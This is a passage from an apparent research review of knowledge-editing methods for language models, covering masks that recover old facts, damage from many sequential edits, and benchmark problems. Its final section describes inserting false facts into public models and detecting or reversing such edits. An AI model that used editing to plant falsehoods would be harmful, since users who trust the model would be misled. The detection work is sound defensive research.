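Holmov and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit three next-word models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They trained masks, which remove selected weights, on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested them on 1,700 others. Before masking, the edited models ranked the old answer above the new one in at most 7% of cases. Removing 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited matrix raised this to 68% to 82% on the unseen edits. For 60% to 78% of the unseen edits, the model's top answer was again the same as before the edit.

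The mask can only delete weights and was never trained on the test subjects, so it probably did not supply many of the old answers itself. Most of them must have survived in the model. The exact percentages are less certain, because the test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits, and a mask might learn to favour common answers to those relations. The result also fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can outweigh a fact held in other layers instead of replacing it.

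According to Holmov and colleagues, the edits work by adding an unusually strong signal that self-attention in later layers picks up. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times its normal contribution to the old one. The mask removed this excess and the later surge in self-attention, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during ROME's edits, success fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to need the weights that the mask removes.

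They argue that this explains why edits don't spread to related facts. That is plausible, but they did not test related facts and examined the signal in only two of the models. They also did not try the mask on MEND, AlphaEdit or fine-tuning, which may work differently.

The survival of the old fact is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that edited models forget history if the edit makes the new name more likely whenever the subject appears. For a question about 2019, "Trump" could still be available, but "Biden" would outweigh it. The problem would then be more that the edit applies to too many questions than that the model has lost the former president.

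### When a model reasons about the edit

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and in those steps they may detect that an edit conflicts with other information. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that take images as well as text. One edit labelled a picture of the Central Library of Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its written reasoning, the model identified the library correctly and rejected the edit.

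The usual test uses teacher forcing, so the model never writes out its reasoning, and such an edit can be scored as a success. Huang and colleagues instead let the models write freely, and counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and another model judged that the reasoning relied on the new fact. The table gives the success rates, in percent, when the prompt stated the edit and the question came with a new picture of the same thing.

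| Model | Picture fits the edit | Picture contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (no written reasoning) | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (no built-in reasoning) | 23.7 | 6.1 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning model) | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' ability to reason against the edit. But in their results, Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained to reason in this way, rejected the edits even more often than Vision-R1. More capable models may in general be more likely to reject edits that contradict what they have learned, and written reasoning may mainly make this visible.

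After its weights were edited with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning and answer in the required format, but some of its answers were still right. LoRA, for example, succeeded on 73.4% of the edits that fitted the picture and 43.2% of those that didn't.

Huang and colleagues' own method, also called CRANE, first trains the model to follow edits even when the picture contradicts them, then retrieves the relevant edit. It succeeded on 96.9% of edits that the picture contradicted. But when the picture was unrelated to the retrieved edit, the model kept the edit out of its reasoning and answer only 68.1% of the time. In questions with several steps, it nearly always used the edited fact, but it got only 40.8% of the final answers right when the picture contradicted that fact.

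The rejections may not have been mistakes. The edits were false, the picture contradicted them, and a person would have answered the same way. A model would usually be less likely to reject a true edit, such as one about a new president, because nothing in the question would contradict it. Any conflict would come from what the model remembers, such as a large amount of text about the Trump administration. Reasoning had little effect on facts taught through synthetic documents, so a new fact with enough support in the weights may also hold up when the model reasons about it.

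### Which consequences are really wrong

All of these tests require knowing what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that this is often unclear. It describes 12 open problems with defining the task, building test sets, and assuming that language models have editable beliefs. Its standard is a rational Bayesian agent, which would revise every belief by the rules of probability after learning the new fact.

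Invented edits show the difficulty best. One *MQuAKE* example has two edits: the creator of the film *WALL-E* becomes James Watt instead of Andrew Stanton, and the University of Glasgow is now in Beijing. The question is where the creator's employer has its headquarters. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked at Glasgow. Someone who learned that James Watt had created *WALL-E* would more likely assume that this was a different James Watt, who worked at Pixar, and answer Emeryville, the same answer as before the edit.

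Rules that hold only most of the time cause similar trouble. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues change the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and expect her husband's nationality to change too. For a Bayesian agent,

new odds that he is Australian, not British = old odds × P(wife Australian | he is Australian) / P(wife Australian | he is British)

Suppose the odds that a man is Australian rather than British were 1 to 999, and Australian men are 50 times as likely as British men to have an Australian wife. Learning that his wife is Australian raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The agent should still answer "British", but the benchmark would mark that wrong. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* proposes a partly synthetic test set for checking edited models against this kind of calculation. It leaves open whether a language model should behave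 like such an agent or like a database.

The objection has less force for real changes of office. A model that stores the facts that Biden is president and Jill Biden is his wife has no good reason to name Melania Trump as the president's spouse, so *MQuAKE*'s results for real officeholders show a genuine failure. However, Biden becoming president does not imply that Kamala Harris is vice president, and a model whose training text ends in 2019 cannot infer it. Whoever edits the president has to supply the vice president as a second edit.

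## What edits damage in the rest of the model

Correcting who is president and who is vice president takes two edits, and the second is made to a model that the first has already changed. Keeping a model up to date could take thousands of edits. Each edit changes weights that the model also uses for other things, so the damage can extend well beyond related facts, and some edited models can no longer write a sentence.

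### How edits add up

Each ROME edit shifts the edited layer's output for every key k, so the shifts add up. If edit i adds the column Lᵢ times the row rᵢᵀ, then after n edits

Wₙk = Wk + L₁(r₁ᵀk) + … + Lₙ(rₙᵀk)

If each edit shifts the output for an unrelated fact by 0.01, 1,000 edits shift it by about 0.32 (0.01 × √1,000) when the shifts point in unrelated directions, and by 10 when they all point the same way. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning when they changed 512 facts in BERT instead of 32.

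Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured how editing changed the norm of the edited matrices in Llama 3. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, rose with every update. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, it was more than 10 times its original value with MEMIT and about 2 times with AlphaEdit.

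This growth affects the whole model because the final vector is the sum of all the layers' outputs, and the model rescales that sum before it chooses a word. Suppose two layers contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum, rescaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71). If the first contribution grows tenfold, the rescaled sum becomes about (0.995, 0.100), so the second layer has much less influence even though it hasn't changed.

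In the unedited Llama 3, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the total size of all the contributions. This share rose to 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% after editing with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited together made up 85%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edits succeed partly by outweighing the other layers, which the model needs for other tasks.

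They also found that edited models were overconfident. The unedited Llama 3 gave facts it knew an average probability of 49%, whereas edited facts got 75% to 99%, depending on the method. Their own method, ENCORE, stops searching for the target vector once the new answer ranks first in every context used for the edit. It also adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective:

λ‖W′ − W‖²

Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tests through 10,000 edits with ENCORE. But it scored only 60% on CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects, where chance is 50%. The unedited model had scored about 89% on these prompts in Fang and colleagues' tests.

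### The collapses reported in 2024

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. After an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J wrote nonsense. In the worst case, its perplexity on ordinary sentences rose from 50 to about 184,000, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

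Such edits were rare. Yang and colleagues found 77 for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2, each less than 1% of the CounterFact dataset. In the two GPT models, the edited subject was usually a single common word at the start of the sentence, as in "Canada is a part of the ___".

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the collapses to ROME's published code, which used two kinds of key where the formula has one. ROME divides by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which is always positive if k* is the same key in both places. With two different keys, it can be close to zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous change. Subjects at the start of a text were the most dangerous because the first token has an unusual vector in next-word models. "The president of the United States is ___" would have been less risky, since its subject comes later. The paper proposed a fix that prevented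 the collapses, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) released revised code. Collapse after one edit was therefore largely a software fault.

Damage from many edits is harder to avoid. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that the model at first slowly loses earlier edits and gets worse at general language tasks. Then a single edit destroys almost everything, including the ability to take further edits. With ROME, the sudden collapse came after 100 to 1,000 edits. The edits that caused it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits, and they ruined the model even when they were the first edits made to it.

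GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits made one at a time with MEMIT. The edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when made on the unedited model, so the earlier edits must have contributed. The paper's explanation is that layers trained together depend on one another's outputs, and repeated edits eventually make one layer's output unusable by the others.

### How far later methods have got

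Several later methods allow many more edits before the model breaks down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, start from the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row, multiplied by a strength called a singular value:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest pieces first

The REVIVE paper found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the strongest directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. REVIVE protects those directions and can be added to existing editors.

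*UltraEdit* (2025) instead normalises each new edit using statistics that it updates as editing continues. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that, with this kind of normalisation, early edits make later ones more stable. In its analysis, successive weight changes become closer to perpendicular and stay about the same size. Perpendicular changes add up much more slowly than changes in the same direction, as in the earlier example.

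*MEMOIR* (2025) reports another method for making many edits in sequence. The table gives the largest number of edits reported for each method, though the models and datasets differ.

| Method | Edits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 10,000 | General test scores kept |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 87% reliability, 78% generality, 98% locality |
| REVIVE | 20,000 | General abilities largely kept |
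| LocFT-BF | 100,000 | Near-perfect reliability, general abilities kept |
| UltraEdit | 2 million | Stable editing scores, general abilities not tested at this scale |

The missing test for UltraEdit matters because, when Yang and colleagues compared UltraEdit with their fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, the general abilities of models edited with UltraEdit declined sharply after 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF has the best result in the table, but the table leaves out the damage to unrelated answers that *KLOD* found.

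The scoring also affects how well a method seems to scale. In *MEMOIR*'s tests on Llama 3, AlphaEdit had 2% reliability after 7,000 zsRE edits. Gupta and colleagues reported a score of 73% for it after 10,000 CounterFact edits, but they used the lenient scoring that compares only the old and new answers.

Editing longer pieces of text into a model can damage it much sooner. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 free-text edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Two earlier methods, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced the model's scores on three language tests almost to zero within 100 edits. With *ManiEdit*'s method, the scores stayed close to their original values after all 500 edits.

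### A theoretical case against editing weights

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem goes deeper than any one method. They collect the vectors that a layer produces for n inputs, subtract the average, and find the directions in which the vectors vary. If σₖ is the singular value for direction k, the typical size of the vectors in that direction is σₖ/√n. An edit that moves a vector by cₖ in that direction causes a relative change of

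Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

For example, a shift of 0.05 is 0.5% in a direction where the typical size is 10, but 500% where the typical size is 0.01. So a small edit can be large relative to the layer's normal output in its weakest directions.

The argument rests on three assumptions. Some directions must be much weaker than others, each edit must be small enough for a linear approximation, and the directions must stay roughly the same during a short run of edits. If T edits then push a vector the same way by similar amounts, the relative change grows in proportion to T:

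Rₖ after T edits ≈ T × Rₖ after one edit

Ren and colleagues call this a worst case. If the pushes went in unrelated directions, growth would be closer to √T. They also found that the weak directions shift quickly as edits accumulate, which violates the third assumption. They expect this shift to make the damage worse in practice.

For the first assumption, they report that the largest singular value in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 was about 40 million times the smallest. This ratio is near the limit of single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, so the smallest values may partly be rounding errors.

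More seriously, the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Rₖ and doesn't show that the weak directions affect the model's answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and offer correlations as evidence. For MEMIT, larger relative changes went with lower reliability (rank correlation −0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Both distortion and failures tend to increase as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues also connect collapse with the strongest directions of the weight matrices, which suggests that the weakest directions of the vectors don't fully explain it.

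The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ren and colleagues made 1, 10 and 100 edits, then every edit in the dataset. They let the edited models write freely and used another model to judge the answers. On Llama 3.1, ROME and MEND soon fell almost to zero on every measure. After all the edits, AlphaEdit still had 69.5% reliability, but it scored only 8.6% on questions that required reasoning from an edited fact.

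The next table gives results, in percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model based on Llama. "Related" means questions that depend on the edited fact. SCR retrieves relevant facts and puts them in the prompt, without changing the weights.

| Method | One edit: reliability | One edit: related | One edit: unrelated | Many edits: reliability | Many edits: related | Many edits: unrelated |
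|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 46.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The low scores on unrelated questions are only partly due to editing, since the unedited model scored just 15.5%. The measure seems to count correct answers rather than unchanged ones, and by that count the model lost about half of its correct answers to those questions after AlphaEdit's many edits.

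AlphaEdit is also an exception to the paper's claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. After 100 edits, models edited with ROME scored almost zero on mathematics tests, but those edited with AlphaEdit scored about the same as before editing. Ren and colleagues did not test ENCORE, REVIVE, UltraEdit or LocFT-BF, which are meant for long runs of edits. They describe their theory as a hypothesis that could prove false, and say that better-constrained editing may still work. Their results strongly favour retrieval over the methods they tested, but the theory does not give a maximum number of safe edits.

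### Choosing between memory and a passage

A model can also keep its general test scores but get worse at using new evidence. Anand (2026) tested this in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* by giving edited models passages about unedited facts.

Suppose a model remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a passage names Sydney. Anand measures which answer the model prefers:

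A = log p(Sydney | passage, query) − log p(Canberra | passage, query)

If A is 5, the passage's answer is about 150 times as probable as the remembered one, and if A is −5, the reverse is true. A model that chooses between the two case by case should have a high A for some facts and a low A for others.

Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, then measured A on 174 facts whose subjects did not appear in the edits. With LoRA at a cautious setting, the standard deviation of A for false passages fell by 36%. The average can stay the same despite such a change. For example, two facts with values of −10 and 10 before editing and −6.4 and 6.4 afterwards average zero both times.

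A smaller spread is not necessarily harmful, because dividing every value by the same number leaves the model's choices unchanged. Anand therefore tested whether the strongest preferences were also the most reliable. He ranked decisions by the absolute value of A and measured the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The average of these error rates rose by 10.7 percentage points. Among the quarter of decisions with the strongest preferences, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

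To check whether any change to the weights would have the same effect, Anand added random changes of the same size to the same layers. The table shows the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread of A (unedited = 1) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
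| Random, same size as LoRA | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious setting | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The random changes did almost no harm, so the size of the LoRA edits cannot explain the damage. LoRA tripled perplexity but left the MMLU score unchanged, so MMLU alone does not measure all the damage. Larger random changes that raised perplexity to 26 increased the average error by 0.088, close to LoRA's 0.107, but they also cut MMLU to 37%. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, too few to detect a small change.

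MEMIT provides cleaner evidence because it reduced the spread by 38% while raising perplexity only slightly. Random changes barely altered the spread, even though they did slightly more damage to MMLU scores and perplexity. The reduction depended on the combination of MEMIT's changes to five layers. Changing any one layer alone had almost no effect, and leaving out any one layer removed about half of the effect.

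LoRA made the model more likely to favour its own answers over the passage's, while MEMIT made it less likely to. Anand then gave the models retrieved documents, always including a correct one, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. Real searches would seldom return such a difficult mix, so the drop in ordinary use may be smaller.

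On a second model, Mistral, the cautious LoRA setting raised the average error by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending only on the order of the edits, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

### Why locality tests miss the damage

A locality test provides no conflicting passage, so it cannot detect the problem that Anand found. After an edit, a model can still answer "Canberra" when asked directly but be more likely than before to answer "Sydney" when given a document that says so.

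A small test can miss even a total collapse of the model. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that had a perfect locality score, although it raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and left the model close to guessing on a test of physical common sense. Another edit had a locality score of zero but barely changed perplexity or common-sense performance. Averaging over thousands of separate edits also hides a few collapses.

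Baser and colleagues found that an edit can disturb facts unconnected to the edited person or place. Tests whose questions center on that person or place often miss this damage.

Scoring that compares only two answers can also hide a collapse. Anand found that three of five combinations of model and editing method scored about the same as guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Edit success was still 100%, and locality looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, whose MMLU score ranged from 24.5% to 51.75% depending on the order of the edits. Anand had used fewer text samples than usual to calculate AlphaEdit's projection, which may have contributed.

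Yang and colleagues suggest checking perplexity after each edit, which requires as few as 50 ordinary sentences. This would catch a collapse but could miss other damage. In Anand's study, MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly, despite the 14-point drop in accuracy with retrieved documents.

### Inserting and detecting false facts

Editing methods can also insert false facts, as the CounterFact tests show, so someone could edit a public model to give a false answer and share it as the original. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, found that five false edits with ROME lowered Llama 3's scores on four general tests by at most 1.3 points. In a separate test, however, ROME left only 42% of unrelated answers unchanged, so a locality test might reveal damage that the general tests missed.

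If the original weights are available, comparing them with the model's current weights will reveal any change. Otherwise, one can look for traces of the edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on models' internal vectors and output probabilities, and the classifiers reliably distinguished edited facts from unedited ones. But the user has to know which facts to check, and Mao and colleagues found that such classifiers work poorly on edits made with methods they weren't trained on.

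In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained other weights in the model to produce the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone, without a list of suspected facts. They used 600 edited matrices as training examples. On new edits made with two versions of ROME, the method identified the answer in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy was at least 85% for types of fact absent from the training examples.

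They also reversed edits without any training. When the edited matrix is split into components by singular value, a ROME edit often appears among the largest few. Removing up to 15 of the largest components restored the model's original next token for 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. For example, GPT-2 XL went back to placing the Greek army's headquarters in Athens instead of Glasgow, but Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

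Removing these pieces can also help show whether someone has edited a matrix. On ordinary text, removing different numbers of pieces from a matrix in GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations if the matrix had been edited and 1.37 if it had not. The averages were closer for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36.

Holmov and colleagues' mask, which also reverses edits, repaired some of the wider damage. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. Both approaches rely on the unusually strong signal that these edits add, so edits made by a method that stops earlier, as ENCORE does, might be harder to detect.

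None of these techniques shows whether an edit is true. An edit to the president's name would leave the same kind of trace whether the new name was right or wrong, so someone still has to check the fact.
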